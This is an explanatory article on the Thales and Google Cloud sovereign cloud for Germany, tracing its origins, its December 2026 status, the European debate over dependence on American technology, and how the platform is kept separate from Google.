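# The Thales and Google Cloud sovereign cloud in Germany

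## The May 2026 announcement and the companies behind it

On 20 May 2026, the French defence and technology group Thales and Google Cloud announced a new cloud service for Germany. Google Cloud is the part of Google that rents out computing power, storage and software over the internet. The service will run Google's technology on separate infrastructure, and a new German company owned by Thales will operate it. The partners call it a sovereign cloud, a term for a cloud meant to keep data and operations under the control of a chosen jurisdiction. People in the industry disagree about how much control a cloud needs to be called sovereign, especially when a European company runs an American company's software.

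Google Cloud (2026) published the terms in a press release. Google supplies the technology. Thales sets up, wholly owns and controls a German company, which manages the platform with local German staff and which Google Cloud describes as "legally and operationally independent from Google Cloud". The intended customers are the German public sector and highly regulated industries. A statutory health insurer, a stock exchange operator and a university hospital are quoted favorably, but none announced a purchase. Thales and Google promised that no third party, European or otherwise, would be able to access the data customers store there.

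Thales will "fully own and control" the operating company, which will manage and operate the infrastructure, but the release does not specify who will own the hardware. Press reports differ on this. Lo Nostro's Reuters report, *Thales inks deal with Google for homegrown German cloud provider*, states that Thales would own and control the infrastructure itself. The Swiss news agency AWP reported that Google would supply the platform, including computing power and AI capacity, while Thales would add the security architecture and sovereign control. Both reports could be right, for instance if Thales buys hardware that Google specifies.

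Calling the service "German" needs a qualification, because its owner is French. Christoph Ruffner, who heads Thales in Germany, spoke of Google's technology "under full German control". Bechtle, the IT company that will distribute the service, adds that operations, infrastructure and data storage will all be in Germany and under German law. The French ownership hardly matters to a customer worried about the US government, but it would matter to one that wants no foreign parent company.

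Thales promised slightly more in the German version of the release than in the English. The German text describes the company as staffed and led *exclusively* by German personnel, while the English omits "exclusively". The German also describes the service as meeting the criteria of C3A, a new catalogue from the German cybersecurity agency BSI, while the English describes it as still being developed to meet them. The English version is the safer guide to the service's status that day.

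When the partners announced the German service, it was in Preview, Google's term for a service that customers can try before its full release. They were aiming for General Availability, when the service is ready for production use, by the end of 2026.

The Preview opened before the operator had a public name. The release refers to the new company only in the future tense and does not identify who was running the trial platform in May. *Google hands over Sovereign Cloud to Thales* (Chizhik, 2026), an article in the trade magazine cloudmagazin, reported in August that Thales was to hold the platform's cryptographic keys by the end of the year, but gave no source. If that is right, the keys may have been held elsewhere during the Preview, and customers could test Google's software but not the separation from Google, which is the reason to buy the service. Chizhik advised evaluating the service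 during the Preview and waiting for General Availability before moving sensitive work onto it.

The partners also linked the German service to one that Thales already runs in France. A cloud region is a geographic area in which a provider operates data centres. Google divides its regions into zones so that a fault in one zone need not bring down the rest, and it tells customers that spreading resources over several regions gives more protection. Thales has one region in France, where its subsidiary S3NS sells the PREMI3NS service. The German region is to use the same technology and operating model, and customers of either region could recover in the other after a disaster. Thales and Google call this an industry first.

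Cross-border recovery is a little hard to reconcile with Bechtle's assurance that data will stay exclusively in Germany. Presumably customers will have to opt in to it, and a German authority required to keep its data in the country would have to do without it.

### Why German customers wanted one

The largest cloud companies are called hyperscalers. Deutsche Telekom defines them as providers with massive global infrastructures that deliver highly scalable computing, storage and networking, and lists Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud Platform as the major American ones. AWP reports that German businesses and public administrations have for years been growing more uncomfortable with their dependence on these three, which together dominate the European market. But the same organisations urgently need the American providers' services, especially their scalability and modern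 AI models.

Part of the discomfort is legal, because the CLOUD Act, a US law of 2018, requires providers subject to US jurisdiction to produce data they control, wherever the servers stand. Keeping data in Frankfurt therefore doesn't by itself protect it if an American company controls it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts handing personal data to foreign authorities and allows heavy fines for violations. The American law works through legal orders that a provider can contest, not through open access, so AWP goes too far in calling this conflict an insoluble dilemma for European organisations. But a hospital or a ministry would rather not depend on its supplier winning such a challenge, and a provider outside American control looks like a way to avoid that risk. The discomfort is also political, and Lo Nostro sets the deal against the European Union's push to develop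 its own technology and rely less on foreign suppliers.

A separate German cloud had already failed before 2026. Microsoft sold a Germany-only version of Azure that cost more than the regular service and was reportedly harder to use, as Meyer (2021) recounted in *Fortune*. Microsoft dropped it in 2018. Any separate national version of a global cloud carries the same commercial risk, because much of what customers like about a hyperscaler comes from its size.

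Whether the Thales service counts as a remedy depends a good deal on how digital sovereignty is defined. Deutsche Telekom describes it as the ability to control digital systems and data independently, "without reliance on third countries or foreign corporations". A service that relies on Google for its software appears not to meet this definition. The strict definition suits Telekom, which sells a rival product, T Cloud Public. Google Cloud took a less strict view, which also suits its business, in a paper in the German parliament's lobby register. It said it did not intend to offer "the" sovereign solution and described a set of products for different needs, to be matched to how sensitive the data are. The May 2026 release contains no such qualification and promises customers that their data will be "fully sovereign".

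Google had three such products on its list when Google Cloud (2025) opened a centre for sovereign cloud customers in Munich in November 2025:

- **Data Boundary** adds controls to Google's ordinary cloud, which Google goes on running, over matters such as where data may sit and who holds the encryption keys.
- **Dedicated** is, as Google Cloud describes it, a completely standalone copy of Google Cloud that an independent local partner operates, physically and logically isolated from the global one.
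- **Air-Gapped** is a disconnected cloud, for customers whose systems must work without any link to Google.

The German service belongs to the Dedicated line, as does PREMI3NS in France. The step from Data Boundary to Dedicated matters most for the history of the German project because it changes who operates the cloud.

### From T-Systems to Thales

Google first planned a German sovereign cloud with T-Systems, Deutsche Telekom's IT services subsidiary. On 8 September 2021, the two companies announced that they would build it for German companies, the public sector and healthcare organisations (Google Cloud, 2021). It was due in mid-2022, with upgrades over the following months. Adel Al-Saleh, then the head of T-Systems, promised clients "full control over their data, software and operations" and was already considering expanding to Austria and Switzerland next.

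T-Systems was to have a smaller role than Thales has now. It would handle encryption and identity management (the system that decides who may log in and what they may do) and exercise a "control function" over relevant parts of Google's German infrastructure. T-Systems and Google would jointly supervise any physical or remote access to the German facilities, even for routine maintenance. The partners advertised the same versions and features as Google's global network, which was much easier to promise because the sovereign cloud would remain Google's and be part of that network.

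The plan became a product. Euro Security's *From pioneer to market leader*, a history of T-Systems, dates the launch of "Sovereign Cloud powered by Google" to 2022. Deutsche Telekom announced GovMarket as one of the customers. GovMarket is an online marketplace where public administrations can find digital services, run as a joint venture of the consultancy PwC and a firm called PUBLIC.

Only a Data Boundary product remains of it today. Google Cloud's *Germany Data Boundary by T-Systems*, technical documentation still online in late November 2026, describes the product as a set of restrictions on folders in Google's ordinary cloud. Customers can create resources only in europe-west3, Google's regular Frankfurt region. For many services, they must encrypt stored data with their own keys, which they must keep in a system outside Google's.

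The platform lacks some of the features that were promised. Customers cannot suspend and resume a virtual machine, for example, or use the fast local disks that Google offers elsewhere, because Google cannot yet encrypt that storage with the customer's key. Gemini, Google's AI model, is unavailable inside the data analysis tool BigQuery. Because Google still operates the platform, its staff can also see some records from its database Bigtable for support and debugging, and the controls that otherwise govern their access do not cover these records. Bigtable splits large tables into pieces and records where each piece begins and ends, using a small share of the customer's row labels, which may contain customer data. The amount of data is tiny, but some German customers wanted a sovereign cloud so that a different company's engineers would be in charge of the machines, and no change of settings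 would achieve that.

In *Ultra-secure, air-gapped Google Cloud*, Williams announced for Deutsche Telekom that T-Systems would also offer and manage Google Distributed Cloud Hosted, a disconnected cloud for German customers with the highest requirements. T-Systems, Google's old partner, therefore sells the least and the most isolated of the three kinds of sovereign cloud in Germany, and Thales has the one in between.

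Thales came to the German project through its work in France, where it reached an agreement with Google in 2021, the same year as the T-Systems plan. That agreement led to S3NS, which Thales describes as founded by itself and Google Cloud. The French design included a separate operator, with S3NS running PREMI3NS as a standalone cloud. At the end of 2025, S3NS obtained SecNumCloud 3.2, a demanding qualification from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI. Google had already said in May 2025 that Germany would be next.

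Thales calls S3NS its subsidiary, while Google calls it a standalone entity. Neither term specifies the shareholdings, and a subsidiary can have minority shareholders, including a co-founder. The wording for the German company is more precise, because Thales is to "fully own" it. If the final structure matches that wording, Google will hold no shares in the German operator and could influence it only through contracts and technology.

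No public explanation has surfaced for why Google chose Thales over T-Systems for the German Dedicated cloud. In the release, the partners made the case for Thales by citing its 2,300 employees at nine German sites, its presence in the country since 1880, and its work in defence, security and digital identity. T-Systems could match most of that and already had German customers for Google's cloud, but it lacked a working example. By May 2026 Thales had already built such a cloud, taken it through a national qualification and trained people to run it. A second region under the same owner also allowed the cross-border recovery that the partners advertise. These advantages probably decided the choice. Telekom's promotion of its own T Cloud Public may also have made it a less natural partner, though that is a guess.

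### Where the project stood in December 2026

Bechtle said the data centres would be in Germany, but the partners named no city or site. They also gave no prices or investment figure. They did not publish their contract, so outsiders do not know how long Google has committed to supply the software or on what conditions either side can leave. The new company had no name yet. Thales also still had to inform and consult its employee representatives, which may be why the release calls the company "planned" in one place while announcing a signed partnership in another.

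A few of these gaps have since closed or partly closed. In June, Google presented its timetable for the German cloud. Finanzen.at's *Google Cloud* (2026), relaying a report by the technology publisher Heise, again gave the date as the end of 2026, with Thales as operator. In August, Google's product page and Chizhik both still listed the service as in Preview.

The company's name appears to have become public in November, in the programme for Google Cloud's Sovereign AI Summit, held in Brussels on 17 November. The programme lists one speaker, Marcus Mühling of Thales, as chief executive and managing director of "Thales Secure Cloud Deutschland". He shared two sessions with Hélène Bringer, the president of S3NS, including one on building Europe's hyperscale sovereign cloud. The programme does not identify Thales Secure Cloud Deutschland as the operator promised in May, and it is weaker evidence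 than an entry in the company register or a statement from Thales. But no other explanation seems likely, and the appointment of a managing director suggests that the company has moved beyond the planning stage.

Google's description of that session covered the project's creation, the French qualification and the service's adoption by European customers, but gave no date for a German launch. By early December 2026, with a little under four weeks left to meet their target, neither partner had announced General Availability.

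## Three views of a European cloud built on American technology

People who disagree about the German service mostly accept that Google writes the software and that a company owned by Thales will run it. Thales and Google consider customers sovereign if a European company runs the service. Many European cloud providers reply that customers still depend on whoever writes the software. The French and German cybersecurity agencies hold that every cloud depends on foreign technology to some degree, so the task is to find and control those dependencies.

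Few people outside the partnership have discussed the German service directly. Most of the arguments come from disputes over its French counterpart, official criteria or American technology in general, but they also apply to the German service.

### The partners: control lies with the operator

Thales and Google don't spell out their legal reasoning in the announcement, but it seems to be that the CLOUD Act covers only data that a provider controls, and that Thales's company, not Google, is to control the data on the German platform and, by cloudmagazin's account, the keys. An American court could still give Google orders, but Google would have no customer data to hand over. The Thales company would have the data, and it would answer to German courts. In the Google Cloud release, Ruffner of Thales promised that sensitive work would stay protected from "any extraterritorial reach", meaning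 laws that a state applies to companies or data outside its territory.

The partners also argue that customers shouldn't have to give up good technology to get sovereignty. Marianne Janik, Google Cloud's vice president for northern Europe, the Middle East and Africa, said that Google would bring power and scale while Thales would bring cybersecurity expertise and local control, so that even organisations in the most sensitive sectors could "innovate with confidence". In the same release, Rudolf Dück, the chief information officer of the University Hospital Schleswig-Holstein, said that a modern university hospital needs large, expandable cloud and AI systems for research and patient care, and that it also has to protect health data.

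Thales intends both regions to meet SecNumCloud, which the French one already does, and two German catalogues: C3A and the BSI's older list of cloud security criteria, C5. Hélène Bringer of S3NS said that no sovereign cloud model had aimed at different national certifications at once before, and that doing so would save multinational customers compliance work. These outside checks are probably the partners' best answer to anyone who distrusts their promises, because the German service copies a design that a government agency has already examined, and customers can wait for the German results before they commit.

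Google makes a related case to lawmakers. Google Germany's *Keine restriktiven Souveränitätskriterien zulasten globaler Anbieter im Cloud, AI and Development Act* (2026), filed in the German parliament's lobby register in June 2026, objects to the sovereignty criteria in a proposed EU law on cloud and AI. Google warned that the restrictions would endanger proven partnerships and the supply of public cloud services. In a blog post on the European Commission's wider package of technology measures, Google Cloud praised the package's measures on interoperability, open source and faster construction of data centres, and accepted that Europe needs significant investment in its own digital capacity. Google has a commercial interest in this argument, but its position is consistent. If control over operations makes a cloud sovereign, a rule that excludes American suppliers would also exclude clouds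 that Europeans control.

The partners can accept that the German operator will depend on Google for its software. They claim only that this dependence does not give Google or the US government access to customers' data.

### The critics: whoever lacks the software stays dependent

Three days after the announcement, the trade publication Euro Security published *Europe's cloud dilemma* (2026), a commentary asking why even a security company like Thales still needed an American hyperscaler. If Thales apparently cannot build a sovereign cloud without Google, the commentary argues, smaller European companies have little chance. Europeans would control the new service's operations and governance, but an American company would still control the core technology and its development. The commentary calls this "managed dependency".

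The same commentary is less hostile to the deal than its headline suggests. It describes the model as probably among the most realistic ways to combine European security requirements with hyperscale technology today, and much better for a public authority than a standard global cloud. The main risk it identifies is that the arrangement will become permanent, with Europe settling for running technology developed elsewhere instead of using such partnerships to gain time to develop its own.

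European providers had taken a harder position a month earlier. On 21 April 2026, the heads of five French cloud companies, all competitors of S3NS, testified under oath to a parliamentary inquiry into digital dependence (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 31*, 2026). They did not yet know about the German announcement, but they discussed "hybrid" offers, the French term for European-run clouds built on American technology.

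Philippe Miltin, who runs the provider Outscale, distinguished three ways of depending on a supplier. Legal dependence means that a foreign authority can use its own laws to make the supplier hand over data. A customer is operationally dependent if it can neither control nor audit the people who administer the infrastructure. Technological dependence builds up more slowly, as an organisation ties its systems to proprietary software and leaving becomes more expensive each year. A separate operator such as S3NS addresses the legal and operational kinds. In Miltin's view, the qualification of the first hybrid service has therefore shifted the argument to technological dependence and the risk of an interruption.

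The fear is that the supplier will stop providing updates, support or licences, a cut-off often called a "kill switch". Damien Lucas, the head of Scaleway, told the inquiry that people too often think only about protecting data. He argued that keeping customers' operations running matters even more, because much of the economy stops when the cloud does. Scaleway therefore uses open-source software and programs it writes itself, and does not depend on licences from other companies, including Google. It also has no shareholders, subsidiaries or staff outside Europe, which Lucas considered the simplest protection against foreign laws that keep changing. Thales, a multinational group, does have such ties outside Europe. Lucas preferred to avoid the word "sovereignty", which he thought had lost its meaning through "sovereignty washing".

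Miltin was more worried about prices than about a kill switch. He said European companies face steep yearly increases from American software publishers and can't easily leave. His example was VMware, which makes software that divides physical servers into virtual ones. Octave Klaba, the head of OVHcloud, described VMware's purchase by the American company Broadcom as a shock that had made customers across Europe nervous. The German operator could be in a similar position because its whole product is Google's software. It would have little to bargain with if Google raised its fees, unless the unpublished contract limits them.

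The critics' other main argument is that cloud companies have to invest heavily before they can compete, and large orders help pay for that investment. Klaba told the Assemblée nationale inquiry that American public contracts worth tens of billions of dollars had helped the hyperscalers develop their services, while European public orders are still in the millions. He estimated that European governments and the European Commission spend about €10 billion a year with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. OVHcloud's annual revenue of €1.2 billion lets it invest about €350 million. Lucas estimated that every euro of growth takes three euros of investment, so moving €50 billion of the European market to European companies would take about €150 billion. Sébastien Lescop of Cloud Temple put the European providers' share of the cloud market at 15%, down from 27% in 2017.

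On this reasoning, a ministry that buys a Google-based cloud from Thales does some harm even if its data are safe, because the order helps finance Google's next generation of software and leaves less money for European software. Lucas claimed that 68 cents of each euro spent at Scaleway stay in Europe, compared with fewer than 20 cents of each euro spent with a hyperscaler. The figure for the German service is presumably somewhere in between, since Thales will keep part of what customers pay, but outsiders cannot work it out without knowing how the partners divide the revenue.

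The providers did not ask customers to abandon the American companies altogether. Miltin said that nobody at the table could replace them overnight. He recommended European services for sensitive data and critical systems, and had no objection to hyperscalers for the rest. He still competes directly with Thales, which is aiming its German service at the sensitive work he would reserve for European technology.

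CISPE, an association of European cloud providers, extends the argument to official standards. According to heise online's *Criticism of BSI framework*, CISPE accuses the BSI of promising independence in C3A while legitimising American hyperscalers as subcontractors. CISPE argues that strict criteria can even favour them. A large joint project such as Delos, a German cloud from SAP and Microsoft, may be able to obtain an American supplier's source code, which a medium-sized European company has no power to demand. The catalogue is meant to reduce dependence, but it could then steer public customers towards clouds built on American technology. CISPE also thinks the BSI focuses too much on keeping the provider running in a crisis and too little on the customer's freedom to leave.

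CISPE's own rules, *Appendix 1 Sovereignty Controls* (2026), are stricter. They limit outside shareholders' voting and controlling rights and include rules on vetoes and appointments. They also exclude directors and executives whose nationality or residence subjects them to conflicting foreign laws, which would probably rule out American citizens. EuroStack, a campaign for European technology, wants public money to go to providers that pass a comparable test. Its *Buy European* (2025) warns of the "Irish subsidiary" loophole, by which a foreign company presents its local branch as a European provider. The planned German operator would not be such a branch, because Google is not supposed to own any of it. Whether the operator is "structurally immune" to foreign control, as EuroStack demands, would depend on how much power Google has as its only software supplier.

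Critics in Germany have mostly argued about American technology in general. No statement on the Thales deal has surfaced from a member of the German parliament, from ZenDiS, the state-owned centre for digital sovereignty in public administration, or from the Open Source Business Alliance (OSBA), the main open-source association. ZenDiS develops an open-source office suite called openDesk. Its spokesman told Deutsche Welle, in a report that appeared in Greek as Liberal.gr's *Το γερμανικό Δημόσιο προσπαθεί να απεξαρτηθεί από τις ΗΠΑ*, that Washington could put pressure on Germany by ordering companies to stop supplying security updates, and that the German state would then very soon be unable to function. OSBA's *Stellungnahme zum Deutschland-Stack* asked for open-source software to have priority in public purchasing, which would put any cloud built on Google's proprietary software at a disadvantage,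 whoever ran it.

German computer scientists had already criticized the BSI in 2025 for agreeing to cooperate with Google. According to heise online's *"Blackmailability" concerns*, they argued that an American president could always "turn off the lights" and that the BSI's cooperation amounted to a seal of approval that disadvantaged European competitors.

The dispute returned in October 2026, when the broadcasters NDR and WDR reported that Germany's three federal intelligence services were planning a shared cloud on Google's air-gapped system, at a cost of at least €500 million. Google would have no access to the data. But the security expert Sven Herpig pointed out in mobiFlip's *Deutsche Geheimdienste setzen offenbar auf Google* that Google would still supply the software updates and that it was unclear how anyone would check their effects. According to UA.News' *German intelligence services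 plan isolated Google cloud*, the domestic intelligence service defended the plan by saying that European products remained a priority but that its ability to act depended on the most modern technology available.

### The agencies: dependence must be identified and controlled

Vincent Strubel, the director of ANSSI, testified to the French inquiry on 30 April 2026, nine days after the cloud providers. He said that he distrusted the word "sovereignty", and then divided it into three parts, which the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 35* (2026) sets out:

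- Cybersecurity comes first. A state that cannot protect its citizens' data, or whose public services attackers can paralyse, has lost some of its sovereignty, whoever made its computers.
- The second part is law. A country should be able to apply the rules it has chosen, without having to submit to foreign rules that it had no say in.
- The third is the freedom to choose the critical technologies that the state needs, which is largely a matter of industrial policy.

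ANSSI is mainly responsible for cybersecurity and contributes to the other two. Strubel compared this division of labour to aviation, where some officials oversee the safety of both Airbus and Boeing aircraft while others promote Airbus. An agency that changed its security judgments to help French companies would be failing at its job, even if the companies deserved the help.

He lists the forms of leverage a foreign state could use, judges how plausible each one is, and checks whether the countermeasures work, without considering whether the state is friendly. He told the Assemblée nationale that the United States is an ally, but that some technology choices last 20 or 30 years and nobody can guarantee that today's alliances will last that long.

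This method can produce different answers for different technologies. In 5G mobile networks, the supplier has to intervene directly in the running network, so ANSSI concluded that some suppliers must be excluded. In a cloud, a European company can run the infrastructure while the firm that wrote the software has no access to the data and no part in daily operations. SecNumCloud therefore allows foreign technology as long as a European provider has mastered it. It does not protect customers' data from the operator, so customers have to trust the operator, which must therefore be European.

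Strubel also rejected the distinction between hybrid and purely European clouds. He said every service with the SecNumCloud qualification uses some non-European technology, whether in its operating systems, its databases or the software that creates virtual machines. He thought "hybrid" was a misleading label for S3NS because its competitors also have American components and no company masters every part of its cloud. He considered who operates the system more important than where each part comes from.

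Lucas could accept much of this and still object that proprietary software licensed from Google gives the supplier more power than open-source software does. Some of the foreign software in European clouds is open source, and a provider can generally keep using and modifying it whatever its original developers decide. Counting American components would not show this difference. Strubel would probably reply that open-source software needs maintenance too. He told the inquiry that someone has to examine how it is maintained and funded.

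He also sees risks in the Thales model. He says the supplier cannot switch the service off because it takes no part in daily operations, but a long loss of updates would cause serious trouble for any cloud. He also wants Europe to invest in its own alternatives, though he expects them to cost more. In the meantime, he sees some benefit in having European engineers master American technology. At S3NS, French teams can inspect and test Google's updates before installing them. Critics who fear managed dependency might consider that much of Europe's present dependency has little such oversight. French administrations, for example, let Microsoft's updates install almost automatically on their own computers.

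The German agency, the BSI, shares the general approach, and on 17 November 2025 it published a joint statement with ANSSI on criteria for cloud sovereignty. ANSSI (2025) summarises the risks of relying on non-European technology as loss of confidentiality, availability and control over infrastructure. The agencies' remedy is to develop strong national and EU-wide security standards. According to heise online's *German-French Digital Summit*, they also committed themselves to European suppliers and open-source technology, after the BSI's president, Claudia Plattner, had drawn criticism for suggesting that less sensitive data could go into American clouds.

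The joint statement's effect is uncertain. The two agencies want compatible criteria and compatible ways of checking them, so that a provider doesn't have to start again in each country, but they promised a joint approach only "where possible". Their predecessors had announced a similar plan for a "European Secure Cloud" label nine years earlier. Strubel acknowledged in April that the agencies still differed over method, because France certifies services and Germany had chosen not to.

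Luise Kranich, who heads the BSI's technology strategy department, has given the bluntest German statement of the agencies' view. Replying to critics of C3A, she said that complete self-sufficiency is impossible and that the BSI doesn't want it anyway. It wants dependencies that customers can control. Kranich also defended showing American companies a draft of the catalogue, which heise online describes as a stress test: if the companies had said they could meet the criteria, the BSI would have known the criteria were too lenient. She told hyperscalers to expect demands that go well beyond "a small project in a German data center".

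Governments have taken a similar position. The *Berlin Declaration for European Digital Sovereignty* of November 2025 calls self-sufficiency "neither realistic nor desirable" and aims for autonomy where it matters most, especially in protecting Europe's most sensitive data. But the officials who accept foreign technology share some of the critics' economic worries. In a paper published by the Bundesbank (2026), Plattner and her co-authors argue that market concentration lets dominant suppliers largely set prices and makes it harder for new European companies to grow. They want political support for European suppliers and compare the task to the one European aviation faced in the early 1970s.

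France and Germany then tried to settle what digital sovereignty means. The *Franco-German Joint paper on Digital Sovereignty* of 17 June 2026 defines it as the ability to "develop, provide, use, adapt and control" digital technologies. Thales can argue that the German cloud meets the definition on providing, using and controlling technology, but critics will ask whether anyone in Europe could develop or substantially adapt the software it runs on.

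### Where evidence could decide between them

Part of this disagreement is about priorities, such as how much a hospital should pay to help a European software industry grow, and no test can settle that. But the three views also rest on different expectations about how the German service will behave, and four of these can be checked.

The partners say American authorities could not lawfully obtain customers' data. Checking this would require knowing what data Google's staff and systems can access, who holds the encryption keys, and whether American courts could give orders directly to Thales or its German company.

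**Would the service survive a cut-off?** Strubel and the critics both take the loss of updates seriously. He thinks it threatens every cloud, but they think a cloud built on one American company's software is more exposed. The answer depends on what the operator may lawfully keep using, whether it can repair the software without Google, and how long the service has run disconnected in a realistic trial.

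Bringer offers certification as a reason for trust, but CISPE argues that a service can meet the German criteria and remain dependent. Comparing these claims requires reading each standard, knowing who verifies compliance, and deciding whether a French result is evidence about a German data centre.

**Is the service worth its compromises?** The partners promise hyperscale technology with local control, while European providers say customers can already get most of what they need elsewhere. Prices and a list of working features would show what a customer gains over a European rival and gives up compared with Google's ordinary cloud.

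## How the platform is kept separate from Google

Thales and Google promise that Google will have no customer data to hand over. Whether this is true depends first on the platform's design. In the ordinary cloud, Google's staff run the machines, the login systems and the network. Google Cloud Dedicated has separate copies of all three in a closed installation, which Google calls a "universe" and a local operator runs. Google Cloud groups the controls into five layers: dedicated hardware, security-critical systems, a checkpoint called the Boundary Proxy, local staff, and a platform for inspecting logs.

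Most of what is known about the platform's separation from Google comes from France, where S3NS runs the design for paying customers. Thales intends to copy it in Germany but has not described the German installation, so the French evidence shows only what the German operator should be able to do.

### The five layers

The platform has its own machines, network connections and load balancers, which spread incoming traffic across the servers. An intruder in Google's public cloud should therefore be unable to move from there into the Dedicated cloud, and a worldwide Google outage should not stop the platform. According to Le Monde (2022), the plan in France was for S3NS to buy its servers from Google and install them in separate rooms, run by S3NS employees, at three data centre sites near Paris.

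The buildings may belong to neither company. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2026), Google Cloud's public affairs director, Frédéric Geraud de Lescazes, told the French inquiry under oath that Google owns no data centre in France and that its own Paris region occupies three shared sites run by hosting companies. He also said S3NS has its own data centres. If S3NS kept to the 2022 plan, that probably means its own rooms in shared buildings. A locked room can keep Google's technicians out, but it doesn't protect against flaws already present in a chip or a server's built-in software on delivery. Thales says S3NS audits the hardware as well as the software, but gives no results.

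Control over keys and identities matters more than physical control of the data centres. A cloud checks digital certificates to determine whose commands to accept, and each certificate is validated by a higher one. The chain ends in a root of trust, a master key that the system accepts without further proof. Anyone who holds it can create a valid administrator account or make malicious software look genuine. In a Dedicated cloud, the operator has exclusive control over these roots and over the systems that identify users. L'Informaticien (2022) reported that S3NS likewise planned to manage identities and the root certificate without Google's involvement. Cloud Landscape's *S3NS (Thales Trusted Cloud)*, an entry in an online directory, lists Thales's own hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices for storing keys.

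Customers can also manage the keys that encrypt their own data, but this does not guarantee that the data is safe from unauthorised access. Strubel of ANSSI told the Assemblée nationale inquiry that a cloud cannot process encrypted data without the decryption key. The key therefore has to be in the cloud beside the data, where the provider can get at it. Wavestone's *IA de confiance avec S3NS* (2026), a guide that the consultancy wrote with S3NS and Google Cloud, overstates the protection by presenting it as a guarantee. Confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted in memory while a processor works on it, is meant to address this, but Strubel considers it neither reliable enough nor widely usable yet.

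S3NS needs separate machines as well as its own keys. In its intermediate product, CRYPT3NS, S3NS manages the keys but Google runs the infrastructure, so Google's machines presumably have to receive a key whenever they process a customer's data. On PREMI3NS, the keys should reach only machines that S3NS runs.

The two clouds have to communicate because Google keeps sending software. This traffic passes through the Boundary Proxy, which enforces the operator's review and approval of everything that enters or leaves. Google should therefore be unable to push an unapproved update, and diagnostic files can't go back to Google unless someone at the operator agrees. In 2022, L'Informaticien described a separate inbound network for updates, on equipment that ANSSI had certified and S3NS had validated. Google Cloud describes the finished proxy as handling outgoing traffic too, which would be less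 safe than a strictly one-way connection, even with a checkpoint.

The proxy's protection depends on the operator's decisions, so if the operator approves a package with a hidden flaw, the proxy lets it through. The proxy also covers only the link to Google. Customers reach their applications over the internet and private lines, and an attacker can try the same routes.

Local employees guard the building, maintain the hardware, administer the platform and answer customers. According to Wavestone, the operations and support teams at S3NS work in France, hold European nationality and have Google Cloud certifications. In *The S3NS universe*, a conference session description, Google Cloud advertises "zero physical and logical access" by Google personnel. The wording on its product page is slightly more careful: "Standard Google operators have no direct access". That could leave room for unusual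 or indirect access, although it may just be loose drafting. Customers also have to trust the operator's staff, whom an attacker could bribe or deceive.

The fifth layer, the Inspectability Platform, helps the operator notice when something has gone wrong. It combines the logs of Google's software with those of the security-critical systems. Having both helps because a compromised program can falsify its own logs more easily than those of the system that checked its credentials. S3NS has its own monitoring centre and also uses the Thales group's, which ANSSI has certified. Monitoring can still miss an attacker who uses valid credentials and behaves like an ordinary user, and it generally detects break-ins only after they have begun.

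### A security patch, step by step

Suppose Google finds a flaw in the software that keeps one customer's virtual machine apart from another's, and writes a patch. The published accounts, mostly of S3NS, suggest this path:

1. Google releases the patch, and S3NS intercepts it at the boundary. The operator can refuse it here, before any of it runs.
2. S3NS diverts the patch to a quarantine environment, which contains no customer data. Its tools open each binary, a program in the form that computers run, and check it against a series of security criteria. They then compare the new version's behaviour with the old one's.
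3. S3NS can also examine the source code, the readable text that programmers write and a compiler turns into binaries.
4. For at least some systems, the operator compiles the program itself instead of using a binary from Google.
5. S3NS decides whether to install the patch in the environment that customers use. It can refuse here too.
6. After installation, the operator watches how the platform behaves and can revert the change.

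In Thales' *S3NS receives SecNumCloud qualification*, Victor Vuillard, the technical and security director of S3NS, described the quarantine and the decision that follows it. The fourth step is less certain, because Google Cloud states that local operators build all components directly from source, whereas Vuillard describes opening binaries, which are already compiled. Google's sentence appears in a passage on security-critical systems, so the operator most likely compiles those systems itself and receives most of the rest already compiled.

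Finding nothing wrong in source code proves little about a binary unless someone has shown that the code produces that binary. An operator knows this if it compiles the code itself and trusts the compiler. If it receives a binary instead, it has to compile the source separately and compare the results. Neither company has said whether S3NS does this for the binaries it receives.

It is also unclear how often anyone reads the source code. Under the 2022 plan that L'Informaticien reported, S3NS could audit the code at the slightest doubt, which suggests occasional checks. In 2026, Strubel referred to a systematic analysis of updates. Both accounts could be right if tools check every update and people read the code only when the tools flag something.

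*Delivering a secure, open, and sovereign digital world*, by the Google Cloud vice presidents Gupta and Haridas, describes the operator's power to refuse updates more narrowly than the product page does. It says the operator can block them "in exceptional circumstances", which may reflect a term of the contract or just an expectation that an operator will rarely want to. Google could not overrule a refusal from inside S3NS, where it has only an observer's seat with no vote or veto, according to Geraud de Lescazes. It should have no shares in the German company.

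Refusing a patch leaves the flaw unfixed, though. Later updates may also depend on the patch, so an operator that refuses often will have a copy that is harder and harder to maintain. In practice, the operator will probably delay a doubtful update and ask Google for an explanation or a corrected version.

Approving an update takes time, and until that is done, the Dedicated cloud remains exposed to a flaw that may already be fixed in Google's public cloud. Strubel told the Assemblée nationale inquiry that about 50,000 software vulnerabilities become public each year and that attackers exploit a third of them on the day of publication. A longer review gives more protection against bad updates but leaves attackers more time to exploit existing flaws.

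This conflict came up before S3NS had a product. In July 2022, Philippe Latombe, a member of parliament who later chaired the inquiry, submitted a written question to the French government, *Offre Google Cloud-Thales*, about a reported plan for S3NS to run three days behind Google's public cloud. He thought three days was far too short if Google sent several months' work by hundreds of engineers at once. He also asked what protection there would be against backdoors, meaning hidden ways into a system. The government replied eleven months later that S3NS would have to meet every SecNumCloud requirement, but it did not address the three-day delay.

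Strubel's testimony partly answers the objection: updates arrive daily, so reviewers should seldom face months of work in one delivery. But S3NS has not published its current delay for security patches. *S3NS & Sovereignty* (Patience, 2026) reports a shorter delay, but for new services, which S3NS expects to offer about a month after Google delivers them, down from about six months. The delay includes staff training, a security assessment and ANSSI's qualification.

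### When the operator needs Google's help

If a hospital's database on the platform keeps crashing, the operator's own staff handle the support call. They can read the logs, restart machines and, if they have the same access to source code as S3NS, look for the bug themselves. That should resolve most cases, but a few will need help from Google, where the engineers who know the database best work.

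If those engineers cannot log in, the operator has to describe the fault or send them evidence, and its staff must approve whatever goes out through the Boundary Proxy. An error code and a written description would usually be harmless. A log file needs more care because it may contain user names or fragments of a query. The Bigtable records in Google's older German product show how easily this happens. The most useful evidence is often a memory dump, a copy of what a program had in memory when it crashed. For a hospital, it is also the most dangerous, because it may contain patients' records and the keys that decrypt them.

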